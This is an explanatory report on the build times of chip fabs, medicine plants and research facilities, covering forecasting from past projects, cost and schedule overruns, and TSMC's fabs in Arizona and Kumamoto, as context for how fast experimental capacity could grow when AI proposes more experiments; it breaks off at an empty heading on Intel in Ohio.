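# How long fabs, biomanufacturing plants and research facilities take to build, and what this implies for AI-directed expansion of experimental capacity

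## What counts as the time it takes to build a facility?

Laboratories, chip factories, drug manufacturing plants and large research machines take years to plan, build and bring into use. Governments and companies record how long such projects took and what they cost, mainly to control budgets. Those records are also relevant to how soon experimental capacity could grow if artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to propose far more experiments than existing laboratories can run. Experimental capacity means the number and kind of experiments that buildings, equipment and staff can support in a given time. Running existing instruments for longer hours can add some capacity, but any further increase requires construction.

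Several papers from 2026 treat physical testing as the coming constraint on science. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that as the cost of producing a hypothesis nears zero, AI will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench" unless institutions change and spending on scientific infrastructure rises. *Scaling Science* (2026) identifies the limits as the samples that tests use up, the work of measurement, and the time that reactions and cultures need. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, acknowledges that capable AI should also make it cheaper to choose experiments and check results, and that simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach an instrument. But he argues that no model can supply a measurement nobody has made, and that simulations need measurements to show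 where they are valid. If he is right, science will still need laboratories however well AI reasons, so it matters how long they take to build.

### From decision to full output

A facility starts as a request for money. In a company, the board or senior management approves the request. Governments tend to commit in stages. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), an order covering the department's projects above roughly $50 million, requires an official to approve five "critical decisions": that a need exists (CD-0), that one concept is the best way to meet it (CD-1), that scope, cost and schedule are firm (CD-2), that construction may start (CD-3), and that the facility is complete or may begin operating (CD-4). The Deputy Secretary approves these decisions for projects costing $1 billion or more, an Under Secretary for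 those from $300 million up to $1 billion, and the programme head for those below $300 million, though each may delegate.

The next step is to secure land. A greenfield project uses a new site instead of extending or converting an existing building. Fabs, the factories that make semiconductor chips on thin discs called wafers, need unusual sites. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) lists a large plot with little seismic activity, steady electricity, about five million gallons of water a day, and some distance from highways and railways, because vibration disrupts the machines. The local planning board may have to rezone the land or grant an exception, and the utilities have to give their approval, according to *Building with Benchmarks*, a guide to pharmaceutical plants from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE).

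Architects and engineers then draw the building in stages, from a rough concept to drawings that a contractor can follow. ISPE allows six to nine weeks for each stage. It also advises owners to start buying production equipment during design, because they must order some of it, known as long-lead items, many months before the builders need it.

ISPE expects a building permit to take eight weeks or more in a difficult case. A US fab has to satisfy local, state and federal regulators. VerWey notes that it also needs separate permits for its specialised chemicals and gases, and that these permits can delay or even halt operations.

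Joycelyn Yue of the builder Skanska, writing for the chip industry association SEMI, divides fab construction into three phases. Crews first erect and enclose the building's shell. Fit-out then turns the shell into working space, mostly through mechanical, electrical and plumbing work. Finally, specialists install the process machines, called "tools", and connect them to the utilities. According to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the construction company Exyte, reported in Semiconductor Digest, a large fab may hold 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, which makes 100,000 connections to fit and check.

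An enclosed shell can look like a finished factory but produce nothing. Owners can leave shells empty through a slump in chip sales because tool installation accounts for about half the cost of a fab, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts equipment at over 80 percent of capital cost, and VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40 percent. These estimates differ, presumably because the sources draw the line between building and equipment in different places. By any of them, much of the money is still unspent when the shell is enclosed.

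Commissioning comes next, and tests whether the installed systems work as designed, such as whether the fans hold the right air pressure or the water is pure enough. Qualification adds documented proof that the equipment suits its intended use. Medicine makers must have this proof under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally enforced quality rules for making medicines.

PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), guidance from an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, sets out the usual order of the tests. The buyer may test a machine at the supplier's factory (a factory acceptance test) and again after delivery (a site acceptance test). In installation qualification, staff check that the machine is installed and connected as the drawings require. In operational qualification, they run it across its working range, and in performance qualification they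 run it under ordinary conditions with real or simulated material. The plant's quality unit and the other departments concerned approve the test plans, and someone must formally release the machine from each stage to the next. PIC/S accepts that good acceptance tests can shorten the later ones, and manufacturers can also save some time by combining the installation and operational qualification documents, which the European Commission's GMP rules allow.

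Validation likewise shows that a whole process gives acceptable results batch after batch. PIC/S normally expects a manufacturer to finish the first full-scale validation before making batches for sale, so a medicine plant can produce its first material well before it can sell any. A company repeats much of this work when it moves a working process to a new site and has to show that it gives the same product there, a step known as technology transfer. The last stage is the ramp, the period between first output and full planned output, when staff gain experience and the remaining machines come into use.

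In real projects, these steps overlap. ISPE estimates that the whole job takes 12 to 18 months, or longer for large or complex plants. But its estimates for three design stages, eight weeks for permits, a year of construction, and six to eight weeks for validation and regulatory approval add up to about 19 to 22 months. Fitting these steps into 18 months requires permits to be issued in stages, so that groundwork can begin early, and one team to validate the cleanrooms while another finishes the offices. ISPE cites no sample of projects for these durations, and they look optimistic. It allows only six to eight weeks for validation and regulatory approval, while PIC/S advises that performance qualification alone should last long enough to cover stoppages, changes of staff and even seasonal variation.

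### One project, four durations

Suppose a company builds a fab on a greenfield site. The dates below are invented for easy arithmetic and don't represent a typical case.

| Date | Event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The board approves the money and the company announces the fab | 0 |
| July 2027 | The company applies for permits | 6 |
| March 2028 | Permits arrive and crews break ground | 14 |
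| March 2029 | Crews finish the shell | 26 |
| November 2029 | Fit-out ends, the builder hands over, tool installation begins | 34 |
| September 2030 | The fab produces its first wafers | 44 |
| January 2032 | The fab reaches full planned output | 60 |

The project takes 60 months from announcement to full output, 30 from groundbreaking to first output, and 28 from permit application to handover. The shell alone takes 12. Any of these could correctly be called the fab's build time. The contractor will quote 28 months because its work ends at handover, but a customer who needs the fab's whole planned output has to wait 60.

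How build time is measured also determines which delays it includes. If the permits had arrived six months later and nothing else had changed, the times from announcement and from permit application would each have been six months longer. The time from groundbreaking would still have been 30 months and the time to build the shell 12 months, so neither would have included the delay.

VerWey calculated that 635 greenfield fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. He notes that this figure excludes permitting and other work before construction. The exclusion matters for his argument that US permitting slows fabs down, because the figure can include permit delays during construction but not the time a company waited to begin.

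Exyte's figures start earlier, at permitting and design. Semiconductor Digest reports that fabs in the United States take 38 months "from permitting and design to the time when they can start wafer production". Exyte's own page gives 19 months for Taiwan, from permitting and design to handover. In the invented project, the first wafers come ten months after handover. If Exyte's two end points are similarly far apart, they explain part of the difference between 38 and 19 months. The mismatch may be only loose wording, though. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* presents Exyte's comparison as one table, with permit and design months in a separate column from construction months, which suggests that the figures share the same start and end points. Either way, Exyte's 19 months and VerWey's 22 don't show that Taiwan is three months faster than the world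 average, because Exyte's count includes permits and design and may stop at handover, whereas VerWey's excludes permits and design and runs to production.

### Baselines and the critical path

A cost or schedule overrun is the percentage by which the final cost or duration exceeds the baseline, which is the budget and schedule fixed at a stated decision point. For the U.S. Department of Energy, that point is CD-2. Suppose planners estimate at CD-1 that a new laboratory will cost at most $400 million, the department sets a baseline of $550 million at CD-2, and the final cost is $605 million. The overrun is 10 percent against the baseline, but the final cost is 51 percent above the top of the CD-1 range. The department does not treat that range as a commitment, and the order requires the choice of concept to be reconsidered only if the top of the range grows by more than half before CD-2, which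 does not happen in this example. Forecasts based on past projects therefore need to use the same baseline, as well as the same start and end points for measuring time.

Whether a delay in one task delays the whole project depends on the critical path. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, defines this as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities, which sets the earliest possible finish date. In the invented fab, the tools can go in only after handover in month 34. If the company orders them in month 8 and the supplier needs 24 months, they arrive in month 32, two months before they can be installed. If the supplier then slips by five months, the tools arrive in month 37 and first output moves back by three months. The tools are now on the critical path, so finishing the shell early would not bring first output forward,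 whether the time was saved by a better contractor or by AI.

### What production plants share with laboratories

Fabs and medicine plants produce goods rather than experiments, but their build times are still relevant to laboratories, partly because many have been recorded and partly because the buildings have much in common. Many laboratories need filtered air at a controlled pressure, very pure water, steady power, or floors that do not shake, and much the same demands make fit-out slow in a fab. Both kinds of building also depend on specialised machines with few suppliers and need testing before anyone can trust what they produce. This testing is also done in smaller facilities. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises the British health service on medicines, describes acceptance tests followed by operational and performance qualification for a clean room. Medicine plants also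 affect research directly, because a clinical trial cannot start until a plant has made the drug, and PIC/S notes that its recommendations may apply to medicines made for trials.

A plant repeats one process thousands of times, and its owner has to show that the process stays the same. Researchers keep changing what they do, and most research laboratories have no fixed process to validate and no GMP inspector to satisfy before they start. The final stage should therefore be shorter for an ordinary laboratory than for a medicine plant. However, DeBardeleben points out that a facility may need a safety review before an instrument can run, and that the data are useful only if someone recorded the state of the instrument.

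Laboratories may also be quicker to build than fabs because they are smaller. Few come near the 40,000 square metres of cleanroom that Semiconductor Digest describes for a large fab. But novel equipment could make them slower to build. A fab owner buys many copies of machines that suppliers have built before, while a research instrument may be the only one of its kind, with nobody experienced in installing it. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where specimens, protocols and instruments can be standard, and factory records are probably a better guide to build times for those laboratories than for others.

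Facilities also differ in how much of their capacity can be used before the project is complete. The U.S. Department of Energy calls the stage at which users can move into a building and use it for its purpose "beneficial occupancy", and warns that a project at that stage may still be short of CD-4. In a building full of separate benches, one group can run experiments while electricians finish the floor above. A particle accelerator can support almost no experiments until its beam runs.

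## How are past projects used to forecast new ones?

The owner of a planned laboratory or factory often sets the opening date by estimating how long each step will take and adding up the estimates. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan this way tend to underestimate time and cost, an error known as the planning fallacy. They blamed the "inside view", in which planners focus on the details of their own project and pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out. The "outside view" starts from those past results. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, points out that this early work rested on a limited set of laboratory experiments.

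Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, later developed the outside view as a tool for executives. In their version, the forecaster ignores the details of the new project, looks at how a class of comparable projects turned out, and judges where the new one belongs among them (summarised in Park 2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*). Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford who studies large projects, gathered data on finished projects and turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The British government made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003.

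The procedure has three steps, which Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, set out:

1. Choose the reference class, a sample of similar past projects.
2. Establish the distribution. Calculate each project's cost or schedule overrun, then sort the overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. An owner who accepts an even chance of being late takes the overrun that half the class did not exceed (P50). One who accepts a one-in-five chance takes the P80. The new estimate is the old one multiplied by one plus that overrun, known as the "uplift".

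The owner may use a smaller uplift for a project that is less risky than others in its class. Budzier and colleagues insist on hard evidence of the lower risk, because without it the forecast would become too optimistic again.

### Overruns by type of project

Flyvbjerg's database holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, and 91.5 percent of them went over budget, over schedule or both, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. Cantarelli and colleagues report that average cost overruns range from 1 to 238 percent across 25 project types. Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* gives averages of 1 percent for solar power, the lowest, and 13 percent for wind power.

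The table below draws on several studies by Flyvbjerg's group. The nuclear reactor figures come from *Reference Class Forecasting*, a set of slides from his consulting firm, Oxford Global Projects. The transport figures come from *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018).

| Project type | Number of projects | Mean cost overrun | Mean schedule overrun | Source |
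|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | not given | 157% | not given | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Dams | not given | 96% | 45% | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Rail | not given | 40% | not given | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Large transport projects | 258 | 28% | not given | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Pressurised water reactors | 128 for cost, 121 for schedule | 95% | 61% | Oxford Global Projects |
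| Boiling water reactors | 46 | 179% | 63% | Oxford Global Projects |
| Pressurised heavy-water reactors | 19 for cost, 11 for schedule | 160% | 125% | Oxford Global Projects |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns against the budget at the formal decision to build, and in constant prices, so general inflation does not count as an overrun. Politicians often commit to a project well before that decision, and the group finds that overruns measured from the earlier point are typically larger. The slides on reactors do not specify the baseline or whether prices are constant, although Budzier and colleagues, who used the same firm's database, also start from the decision to build.

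No published reference class appears to cover laboratories or research machines. The uses that Cantarelli and colleagues describe are mostly in transport, energy, housing, chemicals, and oil and gas. Flyvbjerg's database includes the James Webb Space Telescope, which went 450 percent over budget, but a forecaster can't derive a distribution from one project. Budzier and colleagues studied ten research facilities, most of them underground laboratories for studying waste disposal, but published no overrun figures for them. A forecaster could assemble a class from the existing records of fabs and large research machines.

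Fusion power plants also lack past projects to compare with, since nobody has built one. Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose work the review covers, propose comparing them with other projects that were about as novel and complex. Someone planning a one-off research instrument could do the same, but would have to decide what counts as equally novel.

### Fat tails

Averages are a poor guide to cost overruns because a few projects go far over budget. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average cost overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 information technology (IT) projects. One in six of them overran by 200 percent on average. Those projects contribute 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8 percent under budget on average.

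Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed: extreme results are much more common than in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared the tails of 23 project types by fitting a Pareto distribution. Let R be the final cost divided by the estimate. Above some threshold m, the probability that R exceeds a value r is then

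P(R > r) = (m / r)^α

A smaller α means a fatter tail. *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival's summary of *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), gives an α of 0.92 for IT projects. At that value, 53 percent of the projects in the tail that reach any given multiple of their budget go on to reach twice that multiple. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of a sample does not converge as the sample grows, because another extreme overrun can always move it. Flyvbjerg's average overrun for IT projects rose from 27 percent in 2011 to 73 percent in 2022, when the sample had 5,392 projects, although the mix of projects may also have changed.

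IT is the only one of the 23 project types with α that low. But an automated laboratory needs a good deal of custom software, which may be a riskier part of its budget than the building. Percentiles avoid the problem with the mean, because a P50 and a P80 exist no matter how fat the tail is.

Delays seem to be less extreme than cost overruns. In Budzier and colleagues' data on nuclear projects, one project in 20 exceeded its budget by more than 427 percent, and one in 20 overran its schedule by more than 163 percent. The largest schedule overrun, though, was 2,200 percent.

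### One plan, several forecasts

Budzier and colleagues wrote their study for the Swiss Energy Foundation during a dispute over how much Swiss nuclear operators should set aside for a deep waste repository. The foundation had already called for raising the safety surcharge on cost estimates from 30 to 100 percent, so it had an interest in a high figure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in overruns between waste stores and nuclear power plants, and pooled the two. Their reference class for schedule overruns has 200 projects, 177 of them power plants. The P50 overrun is 40 percent and the P80 is 104 percent.

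Suppose the owner of a new laboratory plans 36 months from the decision to build to completion. If the laboratory belonged in the Swiss class, the forecast would be:

- P50: 36 × 1.40 = about 50 months
- P80: 36 × 2.04 = about 73 months

Only about 5 percent of the class finished on time or early, so the owner's 36 months is roughly a P5.

Ordinary laboratories differ from nuclear power plants, and other classes of past projects give quite different forecasts for the same plan. Cantarelli and colleagues cite an average delay of 23 percent for transport projects. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that public-sector IT projects took 24 percent longer than expected on average. The table compares these figures with those for mines from the Swiss study and for heavy-water reactors from the Oxford slides.

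| Class | Projects | Schedule overrun | 36 months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, mean | not given | 23% | 44 months |
| Public-sector IT, mean | not given | 24% | 45 months |
| Swiss nuclear class, P50 | 200 | 40% | 50 months |
| Mines deeper than 300 metres, P50 | 15 | 50% | 54 months |
| Swiss nuclear class, P80 | 200 | 104% | 73 months |
| Heavy-water reactors, P50 | 11 | 142% | 87 months |

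The two lowest figures are means, and a fat tail usually pulls the mean above the median, so the P50 forecasts for those classes may be shorter than 44 or 45 months. Switching the class from transport to heavy-water reactors roughly doubles the forecast for the same laboratory. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of class, which is a matter of judgement.

Statistical tests are of limited help with this judgement. The Swiss study had schedules for only 23 waste stores, in groups of 14 and 9, and a test on groups that small could easily miss a real difference. Delays at deep mines also showed no significant difference from those on the nuclear projects, but the researchers left the mines out so that they could use the same class for cost and time. In a study of 52 projects described in the 2025 review, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that narrowing the class by matching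 projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate, but the results were less reliable because each class contained fewer projects. As a compromise, Lovallo and two colleagues proposed keeping a broad class and giving more weight to the projects that most resemble the new one. That might suit laboratories, but someone would still have to judge how closely each project resembles the new one.

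### Has the method worked?

Researchers often test reference class forecasting by calculating how well it would have predicted the costs of finished projects. Park instead examined budgets that governments had used. Before the British rule of 2003, a review for the Treasury found that 50 large public projects had cost an average of 38 percent more than estimated. Park collected 39 transport projects, each costing over $100 million, that the government approved after the rule and that were complete before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 percent. The government aimed for half of its projects to finish within budget, and 62 percent did.

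Estimates might have improved without the rule, so Park also collected data on 68 American transport projects. Their planners had used Monte Carlo simulation, which combines many random draws of the possible costs to estimate how often a budget would be enough. Each budget was meant to have a 70 percent chance of being enough, but only 53 percent of the projects stayed within budget.

The two British groups behind the fall from 38 to 5 percent are hard to compare. The earlier group included several kinds of public project, while the later one had only transport projects, 35 of the 39 being roads. The records of the earlier projects no longer exist, so Park treated their 38 percent average as exact, though an average of 50 fat-tailed overruns is uncertain. The American comparison helps only partly, because it has no figures for projects before 2003 and so can't show whether American estimates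 improved over the same years.

Park's budgets also include contingency, the money set aside for surprises, so a smaller overrun may mean that the government set a larger budget and then spent as much as it would have anyway. The forecasting method would still have succeeded, because its purpose is to get the budget right, but the projects would not have become cheaper. More importantly for build times, Park tested only costs, and Britain's Department for Transport applies the method only to costs. The study is therefore decent evidence that the outside view improves budgets, but little evidence about whether it improves forecasts of opening dates.

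Other tests mostly favour the method, with exceptions. Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 420 public buildings in Turkey, which are probably closer to ordinary laboratories than roads are. Cantarelli and colleagues report that, in this study, the method gave the best cost forecasts before design, but other statistical methods did better once the design was complete. Themsen followed one Danish megaproject for several years and found no improvement in its estimates.

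### Why projects overrun

Flyvbjerg traces overruns to two kinds of bias. Some planners are honestly optimistic, while others deliberately understate costs to win approval, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. In 2018 Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this account in an article that accused his group of spreading "myths". They argued that overruns come from changes in scope and from complexity. They also objected that his original 258 transport projects were not representative, and that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns. They preferred to measure from the later budget, set when contracts are signed.

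In their reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the right baseline depends on the question. They use the contract budget to judge contractors, but say that only the earlier budget shows whether decision makers knew what they were agreeing to. They had said in 2002 that their sample was unrepresentative, and argued that it probably understated overruns. Larger samples, of up to 2,062 projects, gave similar results. They also argue that honest errors don't explain the overruns, because such errors would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and 86 percent of the transport projects went over budget. In Love's own earlier study, 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget. Planners had also admitted in interviews that they changed figures to satisfy their superiors.

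Flyvbjerg's side makes the stronger case about baselines. Its argument about causes is weaker, because most projects can overrun even when estimators are unbiased. Suppose estimators err equally in both directions and a government approves the proposals that look cheapest. It will tend to pick those whose estimates happen to be too low, so most of the approved projects will overrun. The interviews are better evidence of deception than the overruns are, at least in the cases they cover.

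Cantarelli and colleagues conclude that the science is "far from settled", relying on a paper by Ika, Love and Pinto which argues that bias and error both contribute. Their conclusion carries some weight because they have worked on both sides of the debate. Chantal Cantarelli signed Flyvbjerg's reply, and her co-author Jeffrey Pinto wrote the paper with Love.

A forecaster can use past overruns without knowing what caused them, as long as the new estimate was made in much the same way as the old ones. The cause matters more to anyone trying to build faster. If a laboratory planned for 36 months takes 50 because the planners were optimistic, the work may always have needed 50 months, and a more realistic plan would not make it open sooner. But if the delay came from the owner repeatedly changing the design, avoiding those changes might save time.

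Love and his co-authors have since raised practical objections that apply whatever the cause. Sponsors who expect an uplift can submit a lower estimate to offset it. An uplift may also duplicate contingency already in the budget. And past projects, these critics say, cannot account for surprises unlike any that have happened before. Budzier and colleagues claim that a reference class does capture "unknown unknowns", since its results include everything that went wrong, foreseen or not. That is true only if future surprises resemble past ones. For example, a class drawn from years when few owners were building would give too short a forecast if many owners suddenly ordered the same scarce equipment.

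### Missing projects and unreliable dates

Most reference classes contain only finished projects. Park left out cancelled projects and those still under construction, and acknowledges that these included many of the worst. The cut-off date also removed slow projects, because one approved in 2012 could be included only if it was finished within about six years. Budzier and colleagues, however, included three unfinished waste stores, using the latest cost forecast as the final cost because each was at least 75 percent complete.

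A forecast based only on completed projects can be far too optimistic. Suppose owners announce 100 laboratories, of which 70 open, 20 stall and 10 are cancelled. A forecaster with data only on the 70 calculates a P80 of 60 months, meaning that 56 of them opened within that time. If the stalled projects have already been going for longer than 60 months, an announced laboratory has a 56 percent chance of opening within 60 months, rather than 80 percent. To avoid this error, a forecaster can treat a stalled project's time so far as its minimum duration, and should report the cancellation rate separately.

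Records of finished projects probably also make projects look better than they were. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that well-run projects keep better data and that managers of bad projects have reason to withhold theirs. Where several estimates exist, managers can also supply the ones that make the project look best.

An overrun depends on the promised date as well as on the construction time. A laboratory that takes 50 months is 39 percent late if its owner promised 36 months, but on time if the promise was 50. A minister may want a date before the next election, and a company may want one that reassures customers or investors. Park quotes the project analyst Edward Merrow's view that deliberate understatement is less common in private ventures because there is usually no taxpayer to pay the difference. If so, uplifts from public projects may be too large for a privately funded fab or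 medicine plant.

Forecasters can get around the problem by collecting data on how long similar facilities actually took, as VerWey did for fabs, and forecasting directly from those durations. Political and commercial promises can't distort such a forecast, but forecasters still need a record of the projects that never finished.

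## How long does a chip factory take to build?

The 635 greenfield fabs that VerWey studied took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, but the average varied considerably by region. He took the dates from the World Fab Forecast, a database that the trade association SEMI publishes.

| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
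| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |
| World | 682 | 22 |

Fabs in the Americas, most but not all of which are in the United States, took an average of 736 days to build. Writers often quote this as the US figure. The US average rose 38 percent, from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. The Chinese average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s. Over all three decades, fabs in the Americas took only five weeks longer than fabs in China, but by the 2010s a US fab was taking eight months longer than a Chinese one.

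Companies built only 22 greenfield fabs in the United States in the 2010s, down from 55 in the 1990s, so a few very slow projects could have raised the average. If 21 of the 22 had taken the 1990s average of 665 days and one had taken five years, the average would have risen by only about 53 days. About five such projects, nearly a quarter of the total, would be needed to produce the whole increase.

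Size doesn't seem to explain the difference either. China built 32 fabs that can each start at least 100,000 wafers a month, and these took 655 days on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. The United States built none that large. VerWey adds that foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC run most of China's advanced fabs, which suggests that location affects speed at least as much as ownership does.

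VerWey's figures leave out permitting before construction and extensions to existing fabs, which companies like Samsung and TSMC build often. They also leave out the slowest projects of the 2010s, because the sample contains only fabs that had reached production by December 2020.

### Adding permits and design

Exyte has worked on close to 300 fabs in 30 years, and its estimates begin with permits and design. Tom's Hardware gives them by phase, in months:

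| Region | Permits and design | Construction starts in month | Construction lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Design continues after construction starts, so the total time is the months before construction starts plus the length of construction. An American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one. Eight of those months come before construction and 11 during it, so even instant permits would remove less than half of the difference. Construction is no faster in Europe than in the United States, and European fabs finish sooner only because construction starts four months earlier.

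Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. He told an industry meeting that Taiwanese drawings omit about half of what a Western drawing contains, because the builders do the same work every day and don't need the detail. Tom's Hardware also mentions faster permits and crews that work around the clock.

VerWey's data help to settle the disagreement over whether Exyte's count ends at handover or when the fab is ready to make wafers. In the 2010s, Taiwanese fabs took 21 months from the start of construction to production, while Exyte gives 13 months for construction. US fabs took 30 months, while Exyte gives 24. If Exyte stops counting at handover, that leaves a plausible eight months in Taiwan and six in the United States for installing the tools and starting production. If it counts up to the first wafers, construction must have become much faster in both countries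 since the 2010s, and there is little other evidence of that in the United States. Handover seems more likely, although Exyte doesn't publish the projects behind its averages. If so, a US fab would need about 44 months from permits to production.

Part of the reason is the amount of work. According to Semiconductor Digest, Blaschitz put the cost of a large fab at more than $20 billion, with $4 billion to $6 billion for the building and most of the rest for tools. Construction uses 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 5,600 miles of cable, and takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Workers make the roughly 100,000 connections between the tools and their supplies during or after construction. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, finishing construction in 24 months takes an average of 7,500 to 10,000 people. Finishing in 13 months, as in Taiwan, would take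 about 14,000 to 18,000. Experienced crews may need fewer hours, but a builder without them can match Taiwan's speed only by employing many more people at once.

Blaschitz says that a fab costs twice as much to build in the West as in Taiwan. Exyte also gives a lower figure, "at least 50 percent" more than in Asia, and estimates that the total investment, including tools, is about 20 percent higher. The building is roughly a fifth of the total, so doubling its cost would add about 20 percent, while a 50 percent increase would add only 10. The doubling estimate therefore fits Exyte's total better.

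### TSMC in Arizona and Japan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, has built fabs in Taiwan, Japan and the United States, so its projects show how much one company's construction speed can vary. In May 2020 it announced a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. Crews broke ground in April 2021, and the company held a ceremony for the first tools in December 2022.

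Installing the tools then took much longer than planned. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install equipment in an advanced fab, and he postponed production to 2025. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan, over the objections of local unions, and reached an agreement with the unions that December. *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, attributes the delay to labour problems, soaring costs and cultural barriers. One TSMC executive told Nikkei that it took "a painful learning curve" to find out which local contractors the company could work with.

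The fab made its first trial wafers in April 2024 and reached volume production late that year, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). Production therefore started in the year TSMC had first announced, and ahead of the date it set in 2023, although the project is best known for being late. The fab still took about 43 months from groundbreaking to volume production, twice the Taiwanese average.

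Published figures for this fab range from three years to five. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), a German report based on Taiwan's Commercial Times, gives up to three years for construction, which roughly matches the time to the first trial wafers. Tom's Hardware gives about five years from groundbreaking to production. The fab broke ground in 2021 and was in production in 2024, so that figure can't be right, but it is close to the four and a half years from announcement to production.

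TSMC had started on a second Arizona fab by December 2022 and planned to begin production there in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed production to 2027 or 2028, and Liu said the timing would depend partly on how much the US government contributed. It later settled on 2028. Then demand for AI chips grew, and in January 2026 chief executive C.C. Wei moved production up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had asked TSMC to hurry, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*.

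So far TSMC has kept to this faster schedule. Wei said in April that the building was complete (ABC15, *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline*). Hartware expected tool installation to start in October, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected it in the fourth quarter. On October 15 Wei told investors that crews were moving the tools in and that production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned (the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). That was still the target in early December. But the first fab's delay arose during tool installation, a stage the second fab has only just reached.

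| | Arizona, first fab | Arizona, second fab | Kumamoto, first fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction started | April 2021 | by December 2022 | April 2022 |
| First date given for production | 2024 | 2026 | end of 2024 |
| Latest date given before production | 2025 | third quarter of 2027 | end of 2024 |
| Volume production | late 2024 | not yet | December 2024 |
| Months from construction to volume production | about 43 | at least 55, if on time | 32 |

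The second fab is ahead of the 2028 date but at least half a year behind the original date. Even if it opens on time, it will have taken about a year longer than the first. Some of the extra time was TSMC's choice, since the company let the date slip when demand and subsidies were uncertain, and the finished building then waited about six months for its tools. The last stage, from the first tools to volume production, went worst at the first fab, where it took almost two years. TSMC expects it to take 9 to 11 months at the second, roughly half as long.

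TSMC's managers hope to build later Arizona fabs in about two years, as they do in Taiwan. They broke ground on the third in April 2025, and Chen reports that tool installation will start in September 2027. The wait for the first tool alone is therefore 29 months, although TSMC may again be matching the date to demand or to deliveries. Hartware reports that the company has cut its construction time for fabs abroad from about six quarters to four or five. This figure probably covers only part of the work, because none of the Arizona fabs has come close to going from groundbreaking to production in six quarters.

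TSMC has kept to its plan in Japan. In November 2021 it announced a fab with Sony in Kumamoto, with production planned by the end of 2024. Construction started in April 2022, TSMC opened the building in February 2024, and volume production began that December. The 32 months from the start of construction to volume production were 11 fewer than at the first Arizona fab, but this gap overstates Japan's advantage because the Kumamoto fab makes much less advanced chips, which require fewer steps and simpler machines.

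Kumamoto's 32 months are short compared with Arizona, but far above the Japanese average of 19 months that VerWey found. Some of the difference may come from the end point, because a fab starts producing before it reaches volume production, and his data do not specify how much output counts. Modern fabs may also take longer to build. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab will make more advanced chips, and the start of production there has moved from the end of 2027 to 2028. In January 2026 Wei said that the date depended on customers' needs and the market.

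### Intel in Ohio

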